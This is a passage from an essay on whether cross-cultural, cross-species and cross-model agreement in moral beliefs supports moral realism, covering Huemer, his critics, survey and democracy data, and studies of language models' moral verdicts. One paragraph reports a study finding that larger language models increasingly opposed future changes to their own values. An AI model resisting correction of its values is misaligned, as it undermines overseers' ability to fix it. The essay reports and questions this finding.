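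Dale thinks the comparison with covering one's head fails. Harming others often benefits a person in the short term, so people left to work it out for themselves might not settle on restraint. Covering one's head doesn't require giving up such a benefit. Dale also agrees with Levy and Levy about the variation in rules and argues that this variation fits a model of simple biases well, even if it counts against Street.

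These doubts about the evolutionary explanation make it a little more likely that moral beliefs track the truth, as realists claim. But some of the doubts rest on the claim that societies disagree more than people think, which would leave realists with less agreement to use as evidence. The idea of a good trick is more promising for them, because people who discover a trick independently have learned something. All cultures use fire because it cooks food and keeps people warm. Similarly, if many societies independently settled on rules against indiscriminate harm, their agreement is good evidence that such rules help people live together.

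Whether this agreement is also evidence that people *ought* to follow the rules depends on what morality is. If moral truths are just truths about which rules sustain cooperation, as the theory of Curry and colleagues might suggest, the agreement supports them directly. On the kind of realism that Street attacks, moral truths are independent of what benefits a group, and rules that sustain cooperation would spread whether or not they were right. Levy and Levy suggest that learning from others may favour consistent and well-supported beliefs, so culture could have improved people's moral beliefs over time. That possibility concerns how values change, so a list of rules that nearly all societies already have is not the best test of it.

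### Norms in separately evolved species

All human societies share an ancestry and an evolutionary history. A species that evolved separately would at least not share that ancestry. In convergent evolution, separate lineages develop similar traits, as octopuses and vertebrates did with eyes. There are hints of this in social behaviour. Curry and colleagues note that many animals settle conflicts by displaying strength instead of fighting, that respect for whoever holds something first is widespread in nature, and that some primates object to unequal rewards. It is uncertain whether any of these animals also have beliefs about right and wrong. But if we met three intelligent species from different planets that all believed one should return favours and care for one's young, that would be agreement in moral belief without common ancestry.

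The game theory that Curry and colleagues apply to humans applies equally to any creatures that live in groups, compete for resources and can gain by working together. Similar selection pressures would therefore be a common cause of the belief, even in species with no common ancestor, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the belief is true than it first appears.

Eyes evolved many times because there is light to detect, so their convergence is evidence of light. Koon's contrast between vision and moral judgement suggests that convergence on moral norms is different. A norm of returning favours would bring a group the same benefits even if there were no moral truths.

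Agreement would be more informative if selection gave us no reason to expect it. Darwin's hive bees would presumably approve of killing their brothers because the hive benefits. If we found a species that lived like hive bees but condemned such killing, its way of life could not easily explain the belief. Suppose such a species has a 0.02 chance of condemning the killing if the killing is not wrong and a 0.10 chance if it is. Finding one species that condemns it would give a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of the killing being wrong, and finding three would give a ratio of 125 if their beliefs were conditionally independent.

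Agreement between species might also have a common cause other than a selection pressure. Any species able to build a science presumably values consistency, and its members might extend the protection they demand for themselves to everyone else simply because they dislike arbitrary exceptions. A realist could accept this explanation more readily. If reasoning consistently is a way of discovering moral truths, the agreement would still be evidence for those truths. But if it only makes a creature's existing attitudes more uniform, species that began with a similar concern for themselves would end up agreeing whether or not there were moral truths to discover.

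## The spread of liberal values across countries

Changes in moral belief help show whether people correct their moral mistakes, especially when societies that once differed come to agree. Rules that nearly every society has always had cannot show this. Over the past few centuries, country after country has turned against slavery, torture and the subjection of women. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Michael Huemer argues that this history is evidence for moral realism. He thinks the best explanation is that these things are wrong and people have gradually noticed.

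### Huemer's argument

By liberalism Huemer means a broad moral outlook, not a political programme. Liberals in this sense recognise that people are moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly every moral philosopher today is a liberal by this definition, but most people in history were not. The argument runs as follows:

1. Over the centuries, societies all over the world have moved towards liberal values on many different issues.
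2. Natural selection cannot explain this movement.
3. Purely cultural influences can explain it only with the help of large coincidences.
4. If liberalism is true and people have some ability to recognise moral truths, the movement is what we should expect.
5. So, until someone finds a better explanation, it is reasonable to believe that liberalism is true and that people have been coming to recognise it.

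Huemer supports the first premise with a long list of trends. In societies without states, other people caused 10 to 30 per cent of all deaths. Europe had about 35 murders a year per 100,000 people in 1300 and has about 3 today. Medieval courts could execute people for gossip or for stealing cabbages, and investigators tortured suspected witches until they named others. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. Few women could vote before about 1920. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards, but about half were when Huemer wrote. The British and French empires fell apart within a century. Huemer thinks that Genghis Khan would have had someone like Gandhi executed, and that Britain let its colonies go partly because the British had a conscience.

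The argument for the second premise is a trilemma. If liberal values have always helped people to survive and reproduce, natural selection should have produced them long before recorded history. If they have never helped, selection may explain why people used to hold illiberal beliefs, but it cannot explain why they hold liberal ones now. A realist can welcome that explanation of illiberal beliefs, because it debunks only what liberals already reject. The third possibility is that liberal values help people only in modern societies. Huemer replies that genes change too slowly to explain the shift. American segregation laws lasted until the 1960s, and nobody thinks racists then began to have fewer children than other people.

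The same genes can have different effects in different surroundings, so perhaps people are born with a tendency to become liberal when they are safe and well fed. Huemer sees no reason why selection would have favoured such a tendency, and notes that aristocrats were safe and well fed without being liberal. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) describes a possible reason, proposed by Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell. On their theory, strangers could bring our ancestors disease and violence, but also trade and mates, so selection favoured people who became hostile to outsiders under threat and more open to them in safety. Cofnas objects that the theory is incomplete, because men never oppressed women out of fear that they were dangerous outsiders. It still weakens the second premise, because selection could have made people readier to adopt liberal values in comfortable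 conditions, even though it may not have given anyone those values.

The third premise concerns culture. Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves to help win a war, but that cannot explain why slavery ended everywhere else. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but Huemer says something else must then have made torture seem less useful, war less glorious and votes for women more popular at around the same time. These changes fit together as parts of one moral outlook, have continued in one direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every society.

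The more independent the changes are, the less likely such a coincidence is. If attitudes to nine issues changed independently, and each was equally likely to become more or less liberal, all nine would become more liberal once in 512 times. If a single influence moved all nine together, they would all become more liberal half the time.

### The comparison with science

Critics of realism often cite moral disagreement between cultures. Huemer answers that people once disagreed just as much about nature. In one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and medieval doctors blamed disease on an imbalance of four bodily fluids. Today astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela agree about how the Earth formed. If people can also discover moral truths, we should expect early error and disagreement followed by slow convergence.

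Huemer attributes the convergence to reformers. In any society, some people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice a few of its moral errors. They rarely see far beyond their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. According to Huemer, reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so society moves a little in their direction. The next generation of reformers can start from there. This account doesn't require anyone to see the whole moral truth, and it allows that almost everyone's beliefs come almost entirely from genes and upbringing.

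Huemer argues that the injustice of slavery can help explain its abolition, even though injustice has no causal effects, because we can explain an event by showing why it was predictable. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery is unjust, and people tend to abolish what they think unjust, then abolition was likely. This explanation still assumes that people can detect moral facts that have no effects. Huemer points out that mathematicians seem to do something similar with numbers.

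The comparison with science helps Huemer in one respect. Most countries learned the age of the Earth from foreigners, so spreading by contact does not by itself discredit a belief. But people who import a scientific theory can test it, and are more likely to reject it if it is false. A country considering votes for women can see whether the reform brought its neighbours disorder or prosperity. This tests whether the reform is useful, but it is unclear what a government could observe that would differ if equality were not morally required.

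It is also doubtful that intelligence favours reform as reliably as Huemer's mechanism requires. Huemer's own example of a defender of slavery is Aristotle.

### Contact, shared conditions and consistency

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the changes Huemer lists were too closely connected to count as a coincidence. Opposition to slavery overlapped with opposition to racism because slavery was often racist. The end of empires helped democracy spread. Campaigners for one oppressed group borrowed arguments and tactics from campaigners for another, and in the United States the movements for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights.

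Countries also influenced one another. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French, and India's independence movement inspired others. States that trade and negotiate have reasons to adopt similar standards, and people tend to absorb the norms around them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 came out of negotiations at the United Nations, so the countries that endorsed it did not reach its principles separately.

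Hopster then adds causes that many societies shared. Many became richer, healthier and better educated during the same period, and many lived through the same world wars. Nazi rule showed Europeans where racism and violence could lead. Industrial societies with worldwide trade also face similar problems, such as how people of different ethnic groups can work together, and these often have similar solutions.

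Reasoning played a part too. People who treat two cases differently feel pressure to name a relevant difference. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat can give up one of these attitudes or explain why the cases differ. Hopster thinks that such demands for consistency drove many campaigns for equality, and that they require no insight into independent moral truths. But as Hopster admits, people can also become consistent by excluding more people. A man who grants rights to his neighbours but not to foreigners could deny them to both. Something else has to explain why people so often chose to include more people. Hopster suggests historical experience and the entry of excluded groups into the debate, while Huemer would suggest moral insight.

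Hopster's case is strongest on who brought about the changes. They came more often from people who organised to demand better treatment for themselves than from experts. If moral reform resembled mathematical discovery, we might instead expect small groups of experts to work out surprising truths and teach them to everyone else.

### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas builds an explanation around those demands. Most people at the bottom of a hierarchy dislike being abused and resist when they can. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm documented that nomadic hunter-gatherers everywhere refuse to let one man give orders to another and share the meat of large animals. Like Boehm, Cofnas thinks early humans lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, until coalitions of weaker men overthrew them. Farming later supported populations too large for this kind of control, and warlike hierarchies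 arose and conquered or absorbed their neighbours. A few dozen foragers can restrain a bully far more easily than peasants can overthrow a king with an army, so majorities took a long time to recover what they had lost.

If this is right, the modern spread of liberalism is partly a return to older values. That matters for Huemer's argument that liberal beliefs look trustworthy because they oppose the biases we would expect genes and culture to produce. We would indeed learn more from beliefs like that, as we would from a species that lived like hive bees but condemned the killing of brothers. But it is not surprising that a majority wants protection from the powerful.

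Hunter-gatherers usually treated only members of their own group as equals. In one survey, warfare caused between 8 and 59 per cent of male deaths, depending on the society. Cofnas gives three explanations for why people came to care about outsiders and about weaker people within their own society. First, people tend to empathise with those they know, as some slaveholders did with their slaves. Second, one group's success inspires others, as when Olympe de Gouges declared the rights of woman two years after French revolutionaries declared the rights of man. Third, people who live in safety become more sensitive to violence. Crowds who no longer saw criminals burned came to object to public hangings, and many countries later abolished the death penalty.

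Some of Huemer's trends may not reflect changes in moral belief. In one comparison, about 13 per cent of hunter-gatherer skeletons showed signs of violent injury, compared with 3 per cent of those from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities. Cofnas doubts that people discovered that murder was wrong when they moved to cities, and thinks that rulers just kept better order. The American murder rate has roughly halved since the 1990s without any obvious change in what Americans think of murder. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people with very high rates of killing, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies to stop.

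Self-interest explains why people demand rights better than it explains why others grant them. De Gouges was executed, and French women waited more than a century for the vote. Animals cannot demand anything, yet concern for their welfare has grown. In such cases Cofnas has to rely mainly on empathy, which some realists regard as a way of perceiving that cruelty is wrong. Cofnas replies that animals evolved empathy because it led them to help relatives and partners who would return the favour. This is an evolutionary debunking argument like Street's. Huemer hoped to defeat such arguments with a fact they could not explain, and Cofnas's answer works for empathy only if such an argument is sound.

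The account is also speculative. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, grants that all naturalistic theories of morality describe only how moral beliefs could have arisen. He argues that they still debunk those beliefs because they leave moral facts with nothing to explain. But as with belief in God, an unconfirmed rival explanation weakens the evidence and does not eliminate it.

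### A kind of realism that self-interest would support

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) accepts Cofnas's history but draws a different conclusion. Cofnas assumes that people who pursue their own interests are not tracking moral truth. That assumption is fair against Huemer, who holds that moral truths are independent of what anyone wants. But an older tradition, which includes Thomas Hobbes, holds that moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends. Arvan calls this view enlightened self-interest realism.

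On this view, the history is what we should expect if liberalism is correct. Slaves are better off free. Their oppressors face revolts, and in the long run usually do better by treating others fairly. Philosophers in this tradition disagree about the mechanism. David Gauthier argues that people who compete for scarce goods can expect others to accept only fair terms of cooperation. Arvan thinks that people who cannot foresee their own future should avoid the risks of wronging others. Peter Vanderschraaf uses models in which people who learn from repeated bargaining tend to settle near equal shares. Historians could in principle find evidence for one of these mechanisms over another.

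The likelihood ratio partly supports Arvan. If liberal institutions did not serve most people's interests, fewer people would fight for and keep them, so their spread is evidence that they do. The worldwide agreement on rules of cooperation could show something similar. But when most people call slavery wrong, they may mean more than that it goes against most people's interests. Arvan concedes that some kings and slaveholders profited from oppression all their lives, and that whether moral requirements applied to them is therefore an open question. Concern for animals is also hard to justify in this way, because animals such as cattle do not revolt against how people treat them.

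### Judging a trend by the values it produced

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), suggest three explanations of past convergence, none of which requires people to have discovered moral truths. Convergence may have come from a single wave of change that could easily have gone another way. Modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had begun in China, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies may instead favour liberal values, perhaps because liberal societies grow richer. Or countries may conform to one another to make trade easier and war less likely.

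Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people today got their values from the process they are judging, so they naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. If authoritarian values had spread across the world, people might now admire the steady growth of obedience. People living at the end of the trend are therefore about equally likely to see it as progress whether or not liberalism is true. Huemer can still cite as evidence the fact that so many countries ended up with similar values.

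People with other values would describe the same history differently. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, might reply that smaller families have prevented hundreds of millions of good lives in the United States alone. They might add that factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

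### How many countries abolished slavery independently?

Huemer plots the dates at which 49 countries abolished slavery. If these were 49 separate discoveries, they would be overwhelming evidence that slavery is wrong. Suppose a society left to itself is twice as likely to abolish slavery if slavery is wrong as if it is not. Then 49 conditionally independent abolitions would have a joint likelihood ratio of 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, while five would have a ratio of 32 and one a ratio of 2.

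A country counts as an independent trial only if it abolished slavery without conquest, foreign pressure or imitation. Most countries fail this test. Many gave up slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain, as Forethought's essay notes, and colonial governments made the decision for many others. In the American South, the Union army enforced abolition.

Massachusetts looks more promising, though its case was not fully independent of the others. In 1780 a slave called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the state's new constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. The constitution took its language from the American Revolution, which also influenced the French Revolution. The slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves by revolt in the 1790s, during the French Revolution. Abolitionists in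 Britain, France and America read one another's work. The early Atlantic abolitions therefore seem closer to one or two independent trials than to five.

Earlier history does not strengthen Huemer's position. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9, independently of European philosophy, but withdrew the ban three years later. Societies that had no contact with one another accepted slavery for thousands of years. If we count only independent origins, acceptance of slavery arose far more often than rejection of it. Huemer can reply that slavery benefited the powerful, who would have approved of it whether or not it was wrong, so their agreement is worthless as evidence. This is a good reply, but he must then also ask whether abolitionists would have opposed slavery whether or not it was wrong.

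The timing of abolition is also a problem for Huemer. Hopster points out that people had argued against slavery long before the abolitionist movement, without much success. Citing historical work by Nigel Pleasants, Hopster argues that abolitionists could succeed only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. The rise of wage labour would then be a common cause of abolition even in countries that had no contact with each other. Moral conviction could still have been important. A cheaper alternative might have led plantation owners to stop buying slaves, but it would not by itself have led anyone to campaign for a law against owning them. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for slaves, and it outsold every other book of the nineteenth century except the Bible.

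Realists might do better to appeal to the survival of abolition, though it adds little support for their view. No country now permits slavery, even though Britain lost the power to enforce abolition. Germany and Japan likewise kept their democratic values long after the Allied occupations ended. But wage labour, treaties and upbringing would probably have preserved the ban on slavery whether or not slavery was wrong.

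### Are values still converging?

The World Values Survey has questioned people in many countries at intervals since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. For each of 40 values, they calculated each country's average answer and measured the spread of those averages. The spread increased for 27 of the 40 values.

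Variation between countries increased most for what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. Between the first and last rounds of the survey, it grew by 141 per cent for the acceptability of homosexuality, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. In the earliest surveys, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent. Variation also grew among countries that took part repeatedly, so the addition of new countries cannot fully explain the increase. Jackson and Medvedev also corrected for the resemblance between neighbouring countries that creates Galton's problem.

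Two qualifications help Huemer. First, values can diverge between countries even as they all move in the same direction. If 20 per cent of people in each of two countries accept divorce, and the figure later rises to 80 per cent in one and 30 per cent in the other, the countries have diverged, but both have become more liberal and the second may catch up. *Cultures and Persons* (2019) reports Welzel's own finding that emancipative values had risen in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Jackson and Medvedev, however, found little change in these values in Asia and Africa, and on some questions, as with obedience in Pakistan, countries moved in opposite directions. Second, the survey's most divisive questions concern sex, death and family life, so countries may drift apart on euthanasia while still agreeing about slavery.

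Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, as we would expect if economic conditions shape values. But wealth cannot be the only influence. According to *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a news summary of the study, incomes rose by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Teaching children to work hard became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong. Meanwhile, the values of neighbouring countries have grown more alike. Contact and imitation would produce this convergence within regions, whereas a moral truth should be equally easy to recognise on any continent.

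Most of the divergence on the seven most divisive questions occurred in the first five rounds of the World Values Survey, after which the spread levelled off. The eighth round, scheduled for 2024 to 2026, should help to show whether values have since moved closer together.

### The retreat of democracy

Huemer wrote that democracy appeared "poised to take over the globe". The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which uses thousands of experts to rate political systems, now reports that democracy is retreating. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They no longer classed the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years.

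| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of people living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries where freedom of expression is deteriorating | 7 | 44 |

The size of the retreat depends on whether one averages over countries or over people. The average country is about as democratic as it was in 1995, with a score 10 per cent below the 2012 peak. The average person lives under a government about as democratic as in 1978, because several very populous countries, including India, have become less democratic. The retreat also extends beyond elections and the press. Nord and colleagues report that torture, a practice whose decline Huemer counted as moral progress, is getting substantially worse in 33 countries.

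Political systems are imperfect evidence of moral beliefs. A government can censor newspapers and imprison opponents against the wishes of most citizens. Many autocrats still hold elections and call their countries democracies, which suggests they expect their citizens to value democracy. But Huemer used the spread of democratic government as evidence that values were improving, so he cannot dismiss its retreat as irrelevant.

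### What divergence would do to the argument

If convergence is evidence for Huemer's realism, a lack of convergence must be evidence against it. Suppose that long-term convergence has a probability of 0.7 if liberalism is true and people can recognise moral truths, and 0.35 otherwise. Finding convergence would then double the odds of Huemer's view, while finding none would multiply them by 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46.

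Huemer could say that moral progress is slow and that bias sometimes sets a society back. This lowers the probability of convergence on his own view, perhaps to 0.5. A lack of convergence then counts less against his view, multiplying its odds by 0.77, but convergence, the trend he set out to explain, also supports it less, multiplying its odds by only 1.4. Antirealists who agree with Hopster that they can explain both convergence and divergence don't have this problem, because they were not offering convergence as evidence for their view.

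Twenty years of democratic decline and forty years of surveys are short beside the centuries Huemer has in mind, and liberal values recovered from a worse decline in the 1940s. But where the current decline is happening may matter more than how long it has lasted. According to the V-Dem Institute, six of the ten countries that most recently began to turn autocratic are in Europe and North America. Huemer can easily explain why a country that has never been liberal is slow to change, but it is harder for him to explain why people who had supposedly recognised a moral truth, and who remain rich, educated and free to argue, would stop recognising it.

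## Language models from different developers

The countries in Huemer's argument have traded with, conquered and imitated one another for centuries. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem more independent of one another, because rival companies in several countries build them separately and keep many of their methods secret. If these models give the same answers to moral questions, they may look like Lewis's witnesses, who tell the same story without having conferred.

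It is unclear whether a model has beliefs or values in the sense that people do, but the argument depends only on whether its verdicts track the truth, as a thermometer's readings track the temperature.

### How a model acquires its values

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. A model that predicts well has learned grammar, facts, and patterns in what people praise and condemn. This base model will continue whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a racist pamphlet, in much the same spirit. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has also used a written set of principles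 to guide this stage.

Developers probably have most in common at the first stage. Any company that wants a very large body of text will collect many of the same books, newspapers and websites. Developers have more choice at the second stage, where each decides whom to employ as raters, which principles to write down and which requests the model should refuse. A French or Chinese company may decide differently from an American one. But the basic methods of the second stage come from a handful of papers read across the industry.

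### Verdicts and reasons

Researchers at FAR AI and Columbia University gave 28 early models about 1,360 moral scenarios, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT, Claude & Co share moral values*. Most models chose the decent option in clear cases, such as braking for a pedestrian, and were unsure about hard ones, such as helping a terminally ill mother to die. A few commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had definite and largely shared preferences even in the hard cases. The researchers attributed this to the second stage of training.

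Newer models still agree closely. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and human annotators. On some questions, the models and annotators also chose from a fixed list of reasons. Pairs of models gave the same verdict more often than pairs of people did, and their reasons overlapped more.

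| | Two people | Two of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, all questions | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in principles cited, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Overlap in principles cited, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Same reason, questions of justice | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The overlap between a person and a model on everyday wrongs was only 0.35. Two people who condemn the same act often disagree about whether it is wrong because of the harm, the lie or the broken promise, whereas the models tend to pick the same principles. Either shared training or a shared ability to identify the right reason would produce this pattern. Machidon and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict. They took the questions from ETHICS, a well-known research collection, so some may have been in the models' training data.

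In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found more disagreement. Kirgis asked 21 models from six developers to rate, from 0 to 4, how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes. The scenes come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one scene about care, a boy laughs at an amputee on the subway, and in one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. A representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes in an earlier study.

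The models ranked the scenes roughly as the Americans had, but most judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more leniently. Models from the same developer resembled one another. OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from that average than the smaller ones, and they differed from it in the same direction, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty.

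Huemer might see this result as support for his view, since more capable models from competing companies depart from ordinary opinion in a liberal direction, much as his reformers did. Kirgis suggests another explanation for the models' views on loyalty. Scenes about loyalty often set it against honesty, and developers train their models to be honest. If all developers do this, and train their larger models more thoroughly, those models will all become lenient about disloyalty whether or not loyalty matters. Kirgis does not claim to have shown this. The study cannot determine which stage of training caused the differences, and it relies on a small set of questions and a single human sample.

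### Other countries and other languages

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues used 90 scenes of the same kind to compare four American models with Mistral, from France, and DeepSeek V-3, from China. They found mostly similar moral profiles. On average, the six models rated unfairness most harshly (2.86 out of 4) and disloyalty most mildly (1.50). DeepSeek gave the harshest ratings overall, averaging 2.69, while the other models averaged 2.10 to 2.29. The models differed most over concerns such as loyalty and sanctity.

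Some of these differences may be noise. Oliver and colleagues had each model rate every scene five times. GPT-4's ratings were fairly stable between rounds, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of disloyalty in one round barely predicted its ratings in another, so they provide little evidence either way.

A model that learned its morals from text might have learned different ones from Arabic text than from Swedish. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this by giving one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart in the languages the surveys used in each country. The answers varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between the countries. Western countries and the rest of the world were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. The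 answers in every language condemned tax evasion and bribery almost without reservation, while those on abortion, divorce and homosexuality clustered around the values of rich Western democracies. Political violence was the only topic on which the answers varied more than those of real populations.

The answers in different languages are not independent evidence, since a single set of parameters produced them all. The result still shows how much agreement one common cause can create, even when the text comes from very different societies. Other models may behave differently. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models with survey data on moral attitudes around the world and found that some matched the data reasonably well, while others, including one large Llama model, correlated negatively with it.

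### Preferences that grow more alike

Most of these studies examine verdicts on particular acts. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences in general in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which event they would prefer in many different pairs. They used the choices to calculate how highly each model valued each event. This gave them a list of 500 numbers for each model, so they could measure how closely two models' lists matched.

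Larger and more capable models had more similar lists, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. A realist could suspect instead that capable models are getting closer to what is really valuable.

Other results from the same research make the realist's reading harder to accept. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, the bigger models increasingly followed a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. Someone with this pattern may prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, but take $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, and so will abandon their plans as the date approaches. Many economists regard this as a weakness rather than an insight into the value of time. People show the same pattern, and the obvious explanation is that the models learned it from them.

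Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. If growing agreement among capable models is good evidence that cruelty is wrong, it is presumably also evidence that developers should not change models' values, but few people would accept that conclusion just because models agree on it.

A researcher might try to avoid the problem with a small experiment. She tells several models that they manage a mining company on a distant planet, where forcing the intelligent natives to work without pay would be legal, secret and very profitable. She also tells them to set aside existing moral opinion and reason from first principles. If the abler models reject forced labor more often than the weaker ones, the result might seem to show that good reasoning leads to the truth about slavery.

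Asking a model to set aside its training does not remove the effects of that training. The model was trained on two centuries of argument against slavery, and human raters have rewarded it for decent answers. Using an invented species in the scenario prevents the model from citing the American South, but does not remove what it learned from text about it. A few dozen trials with one scenario would also be weak evidence, especially if the researcher alone decided which answers counted as moral objections and which as warnings about the business risk. Running the test on base models as well as finished assistants would help to separate the effects of the second stage of training from those of the first, but it could not separate the effects of either stage from the influence of moral truth.

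### Why shared errors are so informative

A teacher will suspect copying if two students give the same peculiar wrong answer, such as that Napoleon won at Waterloo with the help of elephants. Two perfect scores don't raise that suspicion, because good students would give the same right answers whether or not they conferred. How often sources agree on a falsehood also determines the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

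Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public collections of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
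| Same wrong answer, observed | 42% | 60% |

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, and the first answers A. If A is right and the models are independent, the second also answers A with probability 0.8. If A is wrong, the second must make a mistake (0.2) and choose the same wrong answer (1/3), which has a probability of 0.067. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of A. If models that are both wrong instead choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, as on Helm, the probability of agreement when A is wrong rises to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the ratio falls to 6.7.

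That still assumes that one model's mistake does not make the other's more likely, but a question that one model gets wrong is often one that another gets wrong too. Suppose the second model is wrong 60 per cent of the time when the first is wrong, and right 90 per cent of the time when the first is right, which keeps its overall accuracy at 80 per cent. The ratio is then 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.6) = 2.5. The second model's agreement is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

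Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Some of this similarity may arise because wrong answers are seldom equally tempting, so an answer that misleads one careful reader may mislead another, as McGrew's point about lopsided errors would lead us to expect. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. On six of them, the models' answer was not wrong, because the key was in error or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, however, and the key was correct on most questions that every model missed.

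### Shared departures from human opinion

Moral questions have no answer key, but the figures from Machidon and colleagues allow a rough version of the same test. Each of their three leading models differed from the majority of the human annotators on about 11 per cent of questions. Every question had two possible verdicts, so if these departures were independent, two models would agree on about

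0.89² + 0.11² = 0.80

of the questions. They actually agreed on 0.91. Working backwards, when one model departed from the human majority, another departed with it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if they had been independent.

Something other than majority opinion is evidently pushing the models the same way. It could be moral insight, shared training, or a quirk of the annotators, since only three people judged each question and a majority of three can easily be wrong about what most people think. The figures don't show which explanation is correct. The comparison with factual questions fails here, because a researcher who finds that 36 models disagree with a factual answer key can look up the answer.

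### Agreement where no answer is right

Some requests have no correct answer, so a shared grasp of the truth cannot explain why models would respond to them alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, responses from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent, on a measure that compares numerical summaries of their meaning. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

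In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score highly even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically scored about 0.7, which makes an average of 0.71 to 0.82 much less striking. But pairs in the original data were two to three times as likely to score above 0.8 as the pairs with different ideas, so some similarity remained unexplained.

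Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues never asked people for metaphors. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so people's answers might have been nearly as predictable. But Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that the models' answers were concentrated. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80 per cent of the responses used the river metaphor. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett that did include people and found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

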